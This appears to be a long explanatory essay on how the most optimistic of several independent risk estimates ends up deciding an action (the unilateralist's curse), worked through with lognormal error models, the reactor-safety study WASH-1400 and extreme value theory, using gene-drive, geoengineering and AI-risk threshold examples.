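# Heavy-Tailed and Order-of-Magnitude Errors in Estimates of Catastrophe Probability

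## How the most optimistic of several risk estimates comes to decide

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take harmful actions too often when any one of them can act alone. The members judge the action separately and reach different conclusions, and the most optimistic member goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect and modelled it mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It matters a good deal for projects that carry a small chance of catastrophe, because people have few past disasters to check their estimates against, and those estimates can differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

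Suppose that five laboratories can each release a gene drive, an altered gene that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Every laboratory wants what is best for the world. Each separately estimates the chance that the release would set off an ecological catastrophe, and the estimates are 0.01%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The true chance is 1%. All five agree that a release is worth the risk only if the chance is below 0.1%. Four laboratories hold back, but the one that estimated 0.01% releases the gene drive, exposing the world to ten times the highest risk that any of the five would knowingly have accepted.

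The 0.1% figure is the laboratories' action threshold, the probability of catastrophe below which they judge that going ahead is worth it. If success brings a benefit B, catastrophe brings a loss L, and the probability of catastrophe is p, then the expected benefit of going ahead exceeds the expected loss when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which means when p is below B / (B + L). The five laboratories think a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as success would be good, so their threshold is 1 in 1,000.

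The median of the five laboratories' estimates is 1%, which is exactly right. Their mean is 2.7%, because the single estimate of 10% pulls it up. Using either number would have stopped the release, but neither had any influence on the decision.

Real actors also disagree about the threshold. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates the largest one-off chance of human extinction that a planner who maximises total welfare should accept in exchange for advanced AI. At the paper's baseline discount rate, the result ranges from 1.9% to 95%. At the low end, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, death rates stay the same, and extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer. At the high end, extra consumption keeps much more of its value, and AI makes consumption infinite at once and halves mortality. A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, widens the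 range to between 0.9% and 99.2%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. If they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 after a successful launch, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%. Two actors who both estimate the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about whether to proceed, and the one with the higher threshold would decide the outcome by going ahead.

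### The model

Bostrom and colleagues combine the chance, the benefit and the loss into a single number, the true value V* of the project. Going ahead is right if V* is positive and wrong if it is negative. Each of N actors sees only V* plus their own error d, and goes ahead if that sum is positive. The actors' errors are independent.

A probability distribution describes which values a random quantity can take and how likely each is. One way to write it down is the function F(x), the chance that the quantity is at most x. When V* is negative, an actor rightly holds back as long as the error is no larger than −V*, and the chance of that is F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is whatever remains:

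1 − F(−V*)^N

For their baseline, Bostrom and colleagues let the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). In a normal distribution about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A true value of −1 thus describes a project that is bad by exactly one standard deviation of the actors' error. The formula then gives these chances of a wrong go-ahead:

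| True value V* | 1 actor | 2 actors | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 77% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 49.9% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When V* = −1, Bostrom and colleagues say, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead passes 50% with four actors. The exact figure for four is just under 50%, and a fifth actor raises it to 58%. In one of their examples, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. If the plan's value were −1, a single nation deciding alone would mistakenly go ahead about one time in six, but at least one of the twenty would almost certainly do so.

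The model's result does not require selfishness or biased judgement, since the errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. A larger group does not help, because the highest estimate decides. As the group grows, that estimate moves further above the truth, even though the average of many independent estimates moves closer to it. Where any one actor can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto, the most pessimistic judgement prevails instead, and good projects fail too often.

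Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a historical case. Many people there in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. The four governments thought to know the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb had kept it secret. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it because they believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

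### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value. This is the winner's curse, which three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, described in 1971 after watching oil companies earn poor returns on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) reports an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average even though the students tended to underestimate the value.

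The optimizer's curse can arise with only one decision-maker, who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. The term comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average), the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because the choice favours options whose value was overestimated. For three options of equal true value with normal errors, Smith and Winkler found that the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The overestimate is 1.03 standard deviations with four options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overestimate is never negative. Call the option with the highest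 estimate X and the truly best option Y. No option is truly better than Y, so the overestimate of X is at least the estimate of X minus the true value of Y. No estimate is higher than that of X, so this difference is at least the overestimate of Y, which averages zero.

These figures also apply when several actors judge one project, because the highest estimate is calculated the same way. For a bad project with V* = −1, the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16, just enough to make the project look worth doing.

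In one respect the several actors are worse off than the single optimizer. The optimizer's options usually differ in true value, which shrinks the overestimate because an option much better than the rest tends to be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, fixed a simulation error in their own table and found this reduction smaller than they had first reported. With true values of −1, 0 and +1, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. Actors who all judge the same project get no such reduction, because the true value is the same for all of them. Smith and Winkler describe identical true values as in a sense the worst possible case.

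Choosing the most optimistic of several estimates causes less overestimation when the estimates share errors. Suppose two estimates of the same value are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If their errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they always err together, the figure is 50%, and picking the higher one causes no overestimate on average. Five laboratories that rely on the same ecological model will therefore behave more like one or two independent laboratories than like five, although any mistake in the model will affect all of them at once.

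### What a careful actor would require

Sensible bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the prize is worth. Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar precaution for actors who can go ahead with a project alone. Such an actor should estimate the project's value by assuming that everyone else has judged it less favourably, because the actor's decision changes the outcome only in that case.

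How much extra caution this calls for depends on what the actors believed beforehand, their prior. Suppose that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and that the errors do too. An actor goes ahead only if the estimate exceeds some threshold T, which is a bar for the estimated value, unlike the action threshold, which is a bar for the probability of catastrophe. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, find the best T by maximising the group's expected result. With P(V) for the prior, that result is

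∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N estimates exceeds the threshold T when the true value is V. The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two actors, and 1 standard deviation for four.

With four actors and a project worth −1, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a wrong go-ahead from 50% to 9%. For a project worth +1, it cuts the chance of a right go-ahead only from 99.9% to 94%.

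*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that the dramatic numbers apply to actors who follow their own estimate without considering what the others' inaction implies, which rational actors would not do. The reply accepts the original mathematics and adds that even rational actors can do far better by taking a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues had doubted that people could adjust for others' inaction, which requires knowing the prior, the size of the errors, the number of other actors and the rule they follow. Auction experiments by Kagel and Levin, described by Thaler, give some support to this doubt. Bidders made a profit in groups of three to five but lost an average of $0.88 per auction in groups of six or seven. They became more aggressive as the group grew, although in theory they should have become more cautious.

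Another objection accepts the arithmetic but questions the lesson drawn from it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the historical record does not clearly count against people who acted without general consent, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of American failure in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in earlier centuries deference may have held back so much independent action that encouraging it did good. The objection has force against a general rule of conformity, but much less where one failure could outweigh all the successes, and past good outcomes from people who acted alone are poor evidence about projects of that kind.

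### Errors that add and errors that multiply

Every number so far comes from a model in which each actor's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error. Errors in estimates of small probabilities seldom take that form, and the gene-drive case shows why. If success counts as +1 and catastrophe as −999, the value of a release is 1 − 1,000 × p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. The true p of 0.01 gives a value of −9.

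| Estimated chance | Estimated value | Error in value | Estimate against the true 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.9 | +9.9 | a hundredth |
| 0.5% | −4 | +5 | half |
| 1% | −9 | 0 | correct |
| 2% | −19 | −10 | twice |
| 10% | −99 | −90 | ten times |

When errors are measured in value, the laboratory that overstated the risk tenfold made the largest one. The laboratory that understated the risk a hundredfold, and caused the release, made an error only about as large as that of the laboratory whose estimate was double the truth. This is because a release can never be worth more than +1, so optimistic errors cannot exceed +10, while pessimistic errors can run to the hundreds. A normal distribution is symmetrical and has no upper limit. If the errors here were normal with the same standard deviation as those in the table, about 37, some 39% of estimates would be above +1, which no probability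 of catastrophe can produce.

A logarithmic scale suits such estimates better. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so 0.01% lies two factors of ten below 1%, and 10% lies one factor of ten above. On this scale the hundredfold understatement is the largest error in the group, and because the scale has no floor, a more optimistic laboratory could go lower still. Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that his team of oil engineers likewise treated bids as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the bid follows a bell curve. Thaler notes that the highest serious bid for a lease was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times.

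Under the baseline model, a project worth −5 has about one chance in 700,000 of being started by at least one of five actors, because a normal error almost never reaches five standard deviations. This protection may not hold for estimates of catastrophe. Estimates of rare disasters are usually off by a multiplicative factor, which is sometimes enormous. If very large errors are more common than the normal distribution allows, the worst projects are more likely to be started than the baseline model predicts.

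## Errors measured in factors of ten

Analysts can estimate the chance of an ordinary accident by counting past accidents. For a disaster that has happened once or never, they usually have to break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. If the estimate for one step is three times too low, so is the final figure. Such mistakes are measured by the log error, which is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true probability. A log error of −1 means the estimate is ten times too low, and +0.3 means it is about twice the true probability.

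### A product of uncertain factors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, contains a clear example. Commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so there were no meltdowns to count. A team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had to work out the risk from the parts. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The worst accident they considered, with about 3,300 early deaths, required four things to coincide:

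| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| The melt causes the largest type of release | somewhat less than 1 in 10 |
| The weather is of the worst kind | less than 1 in 10 |
| The wind blows towards one of the most crowded areas | less than 1 in 100 |

The four numbers multiply to 5 in a billion. Because three of them are upper limits, the team put the chance at about 1 in a billion. Other estimates in the study relied partly on judgement. To estimate the chance that a broken turbine would throw a fragment into the containment building, the team multiplied 1 in 10,000 for the turbine failure by 0.24 for a hit on the wall and an assumed 0.5 for piercing it.

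If each of the four factors in the worst accident were three times too low, their product would be 81 times too low. Usually some factors will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the log error of the whole estimate is the sum of the log errors of its factors. When those errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Four factors that each have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, or a factor of about three, therefore give a product with a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.25) = 1, or a factor of ten.

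By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution for a wide range of individual error distributions, provided that no single error dominates. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a product of many uncertain factors tends to be lognormal, as *ETL 1110-2-547*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains. The letter recommends the lognormal as often reasonable for quantities that can range over one or more orders of magnitude.

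This argument has limits, because four factors are not many and the theorem describes the middle of the distribution better than the tails, which may be fatter for real errors. Risk assessments add probabilities as well as multiply them, since a core can melt in many different ways. QuantEcon's lecture *Fault Tree Uncertainties* explains that a product of independent lognormals is exactly lognormal but a sum is not. The exact curve may matter less than its general shape. Martz, Beckman and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, found that lognormal, log gamma and log uniform inputs gave quite similar results, while the choice between symmetric and asymmetric inputs made a large difference.

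Multiplying also requires knowing how the steps depend on one another. In one reactor system, a failure would follow if technicians miscalibrated two sets of amplifiers, and the chance of each mistake was about 1 in 1,000. The chance of both is 1 in a million if the mistakes are independent, but 1 in 1,000 if the first guarantees the second. The team had no strong evidence either way and used about 3 in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the true probability had been at either end of the range, this step alone would have contributed a log error of 1.5.

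### How the reactor study expressed its uncertainty

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, the team collected failure rates from military, industrial and nuclear sources and chose for each component a range that covered about 90% of the values. They fitted a lognormal distribution to each range, with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. The chance that an emergency diesel generator would fail to start ranged from 1% to 10% per attempt, and the chance that it would fail while carrying emergency loads ranged from 0.03% to 3% per hour. The ranges allowed for differences between plants and uncertainty in the data, and most were one to two orders of magnitude wide.

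A 90% range of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so these inputs have spreads of about 0.3 to 0.6. Engineers often state such a spread as an error factor, the ratio of the top of the 90% range to the median. With an error factor of 10, the range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. The team gave its final accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. If that is also a 90% range, the spread is 0.42.

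The team based the lognormal curves on its judgement of which sources were most relevant. According to the appendix, the curves may not be the best fit to the raw failure data.

Even when an estimate comes directly from historical records, its uncertainty is expressed as a ratio. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the true frequency could plausibly be 1.3 times higher or lower than an estimate based on 50 past events. With five events, it could be 2.1 times higher or 2.5 times lower. With one event, it could be 4.7 times higher or 19 times lower. The hurricane that killed 6,000 people in Galveston in 1900 was the only one of its size in the study's 73-year record, which suggests a chance of 1.4% per year, with a plausible range of 0.07% to 6.4%.

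### The lowest of N estimates

Suppose that N actors independently estimate the same true probability p, and that their log errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and spread σ. Each estimate is then

p × 10^(σ × z)

where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate comes from the lowest of the N draws.

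To find its typical size, write Φ(z) for the chance that a single draw is at most z. A draw exceeds z with probability 1 − Φ(z), and all N draws do so with probability [1 − Φ(z)]^N. The median of the lowest draw is the value of z at which this probability is one half:

Φ(z) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N)

For five actors the right-hand side is 0.129, which corresponds to z = −1.13 in the normal distribution. With a spread of 1, the lowest of the five estimates is typically 10^1.13, or about 13, times too low. The table below repeats the calculation for other group sizes and spreads. The 0.42 column uses the spread implied by the reactor study's factor of 5.

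| Number of actors | Median lowest z | σ = 0.42 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | −0.54 | 1.7 times too low | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 5 | −1.13 | 3.0 times | 13 times | 180 times |
| 10 | −1.50 | 4.3 times | 32 times | 990 times |
| 20 | −1.82 | 6.0 times | 67 times | 4,400 times |
| 100 | −2.46 | 11 times | 290 times | 84,000 times |

The size of the group matters less than the spread. Going from five actors to a hundred moves the lowest z from −1.13 to −2.46, which roughly doubles the log error. Doubling the spread doubles it exactly. Five actors with a spread of 2 produce a worse minimum than twenty with a spread of 1.

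These are medians, and the lowest estimate varies widely. With five actors and a spread of 1, it is more than 200 times too low about one time in twenty. About as often, it is less than 1.4 times too low, or is too high.

### When a low estimate changes the decision

An actor goes ahead if the estimate falls below the action threshold, A. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is

1 − [1 − Φ(log₁₀(A/p) / σ)]^N

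This is Bostrom and colleagues' formula on a logarithmic scale. It replaces the project's true value with the distance between the true risk and the threshold, measured in spreads.

In the gene-drive case, the true risk was 1% and the threshold 0.1%, so an estimate has to be ten times too low to cause a release. With σ = 1, that is an error of one standard deviation. The chance of a wrong release is therefore the same as for a project worth −1 in the baseline model, which is 16% for a single actor, 58% for at least one of five and 82% for at least one of ten. The table compares this case with other values of σ and with a true risk of 10%.

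| True risk | Spread | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.9% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 1% | 2 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.42 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 2 | 16% | 58% | 82% |

If the reactor study's factor of 5 applied to the gene drive, the group would rarely make the mistake, and almost never if the true risk were 10%. But with a spread of 2, a project whose true risk is a hundred times the threshold is as likely to go ahead as a project at ten times the threshold with a spread of 1.

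Because probabilities cannot fall below zero, an estimate of a 1% risk can be at most one percentage point too low, but it can be too low by any factor. With σ = 1, the lowest of five estimates is typically 0.07%, which is 0.93 percentage points too low, or too low by a factor of 13. The lowest of a hundred is typically 0.003%, which is 0.997 points too low, or too low by a factor of 290.

For a yes-or-no decision, this difference matters only if it moves the estimate across the 0.1% threshold. If the true risk is 1%, a laboratory that estimates 0.09% and one that estimates one in a billion will both release the gene drive and expose the world to the same risk. If the true risk is below 0.1%, underestimating it does no harm, because releasing is the right choice anyway. But if a laboratory also uses its estimate to decide how much to spend on safeguards, each further factor of ten in the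 error could lead it to spend less.

The damage that a group should expect depends on both the chance of a mistake and its cost. For the gene drive, where a release is worth 1 − 1,000 × p, five actors with a spread of 1 give these results:

| True risk | Value of a release | Chance that one of five goes ahead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −1 | 91% | 0.9 |
| 1% | −9 | 58% | 5.2 |
| 10% | −99 | 11% | 10.8 |
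| 50% | −499 | 1.7% | 8.6 |

Projects with a true risk just above the threshold go ahead most often, but they cause little damage. The expected loss is highest when the true risk is about 11%, more than a hundred times the threshold. As the true risk rises from 1% to 10%, the loss from a release grows elevenfold, while the chance that someone goes ahead falls only about fivefold. Very bad projects hardly ever start in the baseline model, but when errors are multiplicative, these projects can add more to the expected loss than mediocre ones.

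### Two meanings of "unbiased"

All these figures assume that the estimates are median-unbiased, meaning that half are too high and half too low. The word "unbiased" more often refers to mean-unbiased estimates, whose arithmetic mean is correct. The two definitions agree when errors are additive and normally distributed. They differ greatly when errors are multiplicative, because an estimate ten times too high exceeds the true probability p by 9p, while one ten times too low falls short by only 0.9p.

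The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by 10^(1.15 × σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm. The mean is about 1.6 times the median when σ is 0.42, 14 times when σ is 1, and 40,000 times when σ is 2.

Suppose a group's estimates of a small risk have a spread of 1 and their arithmetic average is correct. A few very high estimates raise the average, so seven out of eight estimates are too low, and the median is a factor of 14 below the true risk. A typical member is therefore too optimistic even before any selection. The lowest of five estimates is typically a factor of 190 below the true risk.

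For larger risks the effect is a little weaker, because no estimate can exceed 100%. If the true risk is 1% and estimates above 100% are counted as 100%, the median estimate is 12 times too low. In the gene-drive case, a single laboratory with mean-unbiased estimates would wrongly go ahead 54% of the time, versus 16% with median-unbiased estimates. Among five laboratories with mean-unbiased estimates, at least one would wrongly go ahead 98% of the time. So even if a group's estimates have been right on average, that is little reassurance when any member can act alone.

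The distinction also matters when analysts add up risks. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, points out that risk assessors customarily report medians and that adding these medians is a mistake. The error is substantial when the uncertainties are large. If ten accident sequences each have a median probability of 1 in a million and a spread of 1, the medians add up to 10 in a million, but the means, which can properly be added, come to about 140 in a million. Someone who adds medians to find the risk of a core melt, or the risk from a whole population of reactors, will report a total well below the expected one.

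An actor who is uncertain about the probability of catastrophe should compare the mean of the probabilities it considers possible with the threshold, because the expected loss from going ahead depends on that mean. In the gene-drive case, the most optimistic laboratory estimated the risk at 0.01%. If that was its median and its uncertainty was lognormal with a spread of 1, its mean was 0.14%, which is above the threshold of 0.1%, so the laboratory should not have gone ahead even by its own estimate.

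The mean is hard to estimate because it depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about. With a spread of 1, about 62% of the mean comes from the 2.3% of values that are more than a hundred times the median. A small change in that region alters the mean but barely affects the median. According to a US Department of Energy standard on earthquake hazards, median estimates appear to be stable. This is a good reason to report them, but a median should come with its spread because readers need both to calculate the mean.

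### Errors that the actors share

So far each actor's error has been independent of the others'. But real estimates often draw on the same data, and some of the sources behind the reactor study's failure rates had reused figures from other sources. The correlation ρ between actors' log errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

If every pair of actors has the same correlation, each log error has two parts:

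log error = σ√ρ × c + σ√(1 − ρ) × u

Here c is a standard normal draw shared by all the actors, and u is a separate draw for each actor. The variances of the two parts add up to σ², so each actor taken alone is as accurate as before.

The most optimistic actor is the one with the lowest u, since c is the same for everyone. Selection therefore acts only on the independent part, and the lowest estimate is

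p × 10^(σ√ρ × c) × 10^(σ√(1 − ρ) × z)

where z is again the lowest of N standard normal draws. The first power of ten is the shared error, which remains in every estimate whichever one decides. The second is the effect of picking the lowest, which shrinks as the correlation rises. With a spread of 1, a true risk of 1% and a threshold of 0.1%, the results are:

| Correlation | Typical size of the shared error | Lowest of five, compared with the shared estimate | Chance that one of five goes ahead | Chance that one of ten goes ahead |
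|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 13 times lower | 58% | 82% |
| 0.5 | a factor of 5 | 6.3 times lower | 41% | 54% |
| 0.9 | a factor of 9 | 2.3 times lower | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | a factor of 10 | the same | 16% | 16% |

The shared estimate is the one the actors would reach if none of them made an individual error. In the table, its typical range is one standard deviation in either direction.

When the correlation between actors' errors is 0.9, ten actors are hardly more dangerous than five, and when it is 1, any number of actors is only as dangerous as one. The remaining 16% comes from the shared error, and no rule for choosing or combining the estimates can remove it. If every laboratory relied on the same mistaken model, a vote would not stop a release, because they would all vote in favor.

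Shared errors also make a group look more accurate than it is. The visible disagreement reflects only the independent part of the errors, σ√(1 − ρ). With a spread σ of 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.9, this is 0.32, so the estimates typically differ from their shared centre by a factor of two, although each is still typically wrong by a factor of ten. An observer who took the visible disagreement for the full uncertainty would underestimate the spread by a factor of three.

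Comparing groups that work separately can expose some of this hidden error. According to DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute both estimated earthquake hazards, but they gathered expert opinion differently, used very different numbers of models of ground shaking, and weighted those models differently. Livermore's probabilities for a given strength of shaking were close to lognormal, while the Institute's were skewed strongly towards low values. Experts within each study shared its methods, so agreement among them could not have revealed the difference.

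## Extreme value theory and the lowest of N estimates

If log errors are normal with a spread of 1, the lowest of five estimates is typically 13 times too low. An error distribution with a different tail would give a different figure. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of many random draws, sorts tails into a few types and gives the rate at which the lowest estimate falls as the group grows.

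An estimate's shortfall is its log error with the sign reversed, so an estimate a hundred times too low has a shortfall of 2. The lowest estimate has the largest shortfall, so the theory of maxima applies to it. *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, treats minima in general this way, by reversing every sign.

### The limit theorem

Write F(x) for the chance that a single shortfall is at most x. The largest of N independent shortfalls, M_N, is at most x only if all of them are, and the chance of that is F(x)^N. For any x that a shortfall can exceed, this chance shrinks to zero as N grows. That means only that a large enough group will sooner or later produce an error worse than x. To learn more, one has to follow the maximum as it moves. Subtract a location b_N, divide by a width a_N, let both change with N, and see whether the distribution of the result settles into a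 fixed shape G:

Pr[(M_N − b_N) / a_N ≤ x] = F(a_N × x + b_N)^N → G(x)

According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution converges to a limit G that is not concentrated on a single value, then G has one of three shapes, apart from its location and width. In the formulas, α is a positive number that depends on the tail.

| Type | G(x) | Tail of a single draw | Effect of k times as many draws |
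|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)), for every x | falls faster than any power law | moves the curve up by ln k |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x above 0 | follows a power law, x^(−α) | stretches the curve by k^(1/α) |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x below 0 | stops at an end point | squeezes the curve towards the end point by k^(1/α) |

The last column shows why there are so few types. The largest of a thousand shortfalls is also the largest of ten group maxima, one for each hundred. If the maximum of a hundred has the limiting shape, then the maximum of ten draws from that shape must have it too, apart from location and width. Very few curves have this property. Raising the Gumbel curve to the power k gives exp(−k × e^(−x)), which is the same curve shifted right by ln k, the natural logarithm of k. The same operation stretches the Fréchet curve and squeezes the Weibull curve without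 changing the shape of either.

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published one of the earliest papers on the subject in 1927. A year later the statisticians Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member*, identified all three types. Richard von Mises then put them into a single formula,

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξx]^(−1/ξ))

where the shape parameter ξ is positive for the Fréchet type (with α = 1/ξ), negative for the Weibull type and zero, as a limit, for the Gumbel type. Boris Gnedenko gave the first rigorous proof in 1943 and worked out which distributions lead to which limit, a problem that Laurens de Haan finished in his 1970 thesis. Emil Gumbel and the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull gave their names to the other two types. According to Smith and Weissman, Weibull was studying the strength of materials and reasoned that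 a system of independent parts is as strong as its weakest part, which is a minimum, like the lowest estimate.

The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for sums, but it does not guarantee that a limit exists. This matters little in practice, because almost all textbook continuous distributions have one (Morozov, 2023, *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*).

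### How fast the lowest estimate falls

The largest shortfall among N actors is usually close to the value that a single actor exceeds with probability 1/N, because about one of the N actors will exceed that value. This gives a quick way to find how fast the largest shortfall grows with N.

Errors may have a floor. If a survey offers no answer below one in a million and the true probability is 1 in 10,000, no estimate can fall short by more than 2 orders of magnitude. If every log error between −1.35 and +1.35, a factor of 22 either way, is equally likely, the largest shortfall approaches 1.35 as actors are added, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The median largest shortfall is 1.00 with five actors and 1.33 with a hundred. This is the Weibull type, the only one under which adding actors eventually stops making the largest shortfall noticeably worse.

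Normal errors belong to the Gumbel type. The chance of a shortfall beyond b falls roughly as e^(−b²/2σ²), and setting this equal to 1/N gives

b ≈ σ√(2 ln N)

orders of magnitude. The formula describes the growth well and the actual size badly. For a hundred actors with σ = 1 it gives 3.03, whereas one normal draw in a hundred exceeds 2.33. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, prove that the square of the one-in-N value lies between 2 ln N − ln(4π ln N) and 2 ln N. For a hundred actors that puts the value between 2.27 and 3.03, and the truth is close to the bottom of the range.

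Exponential errors are of the Gumbel type too, but they grow much faster. Suppose that the chance of a shortfall beyond b falls as e^(−b/s), where s is a scale in orders of magnitude. Then b ≈ s × ln N, and the lowest estimate is roughly

p × 10^(−s ln N) = p × N^(−2.3s)

The lowest estimate therefore falls as a power of the number of actors. With s = 0.97, which makes the middle half of the errors as wide as for a normal distribution with σ = 1, each tenfold increase in the number of actors lowers the lowest estimate by a factor of about 170. For normal errors with σ = 1, going from ten actors to a hundred lowers it by a factor of nine, and going from a hundred to a thousand lowers it by a factor of less than six.

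When large errors are more common than the normal curve allows, statisticians often use the Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. The fewer its degrees of freedom, ν, the fatter the tails. The chance of a shortfall beyond b eventually falls as b^(−ν), so it reaches 1/N when b is proportional to N^(1/ν). This is the Fréchet type, in which the number of orders of magnitude grows as a power of N. With ν = 3, making a large group eight times larger typically doubles the number of orders of magnitude by which its lowest estimate is wrong, so an estimate that was ten thousand times too low becomes one that is a hundred million times too low. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014), a paper on finding the source with the most extreme values, proves that the average of the largest of N draws with a power-law tail of power α also grows as N^(1/α) if α is above 1.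 If α is 1 or less, even a single draw has an infinite average.

These rates assume independent errors. Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, notes that the limits also hold for dependent draws, as Leadbetter showed in 1974, provided there is no long-range dependence between extreme values. An error that all actors share violates this condition, so the growth rates apply only to the independent part of the errors. For normal errors with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of a hundred estimates is typically 1.74 orders of magnitude below the level set by the shared error, compared with 2.46 when the errors are independent.

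### The type depends on the scale

The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but not of the Fréchet type. Its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law. Smith and Weissman accordingly derive a Gumbel limit for the largest of many lognormal draws. They also find a Gumbel limit for the smallest. Although the lower bound at zero might suggest the Weibull type, lognormal values become so rare near zero that the bound does not affect the limit. Estimates of a probability are lognormal when their log errors are normal, so these results apply to them.

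The type can also change with the scale of measurement. The same lowest estimate has a shortfall, a value as a probability, and an error factor, meaning the number of times by which it is too low. These are three ways of writing one number, but their limits can differ:

| Log errors | Shortfall | Estimated probability | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weibull | Weibull | Weibull |
| Normal | Gumbel | Gumbel | Gumbel |
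| Exponential tails | Gumbel | Weibull | Fréchet |
| Student-t | Fréchet | no limit | no limit |

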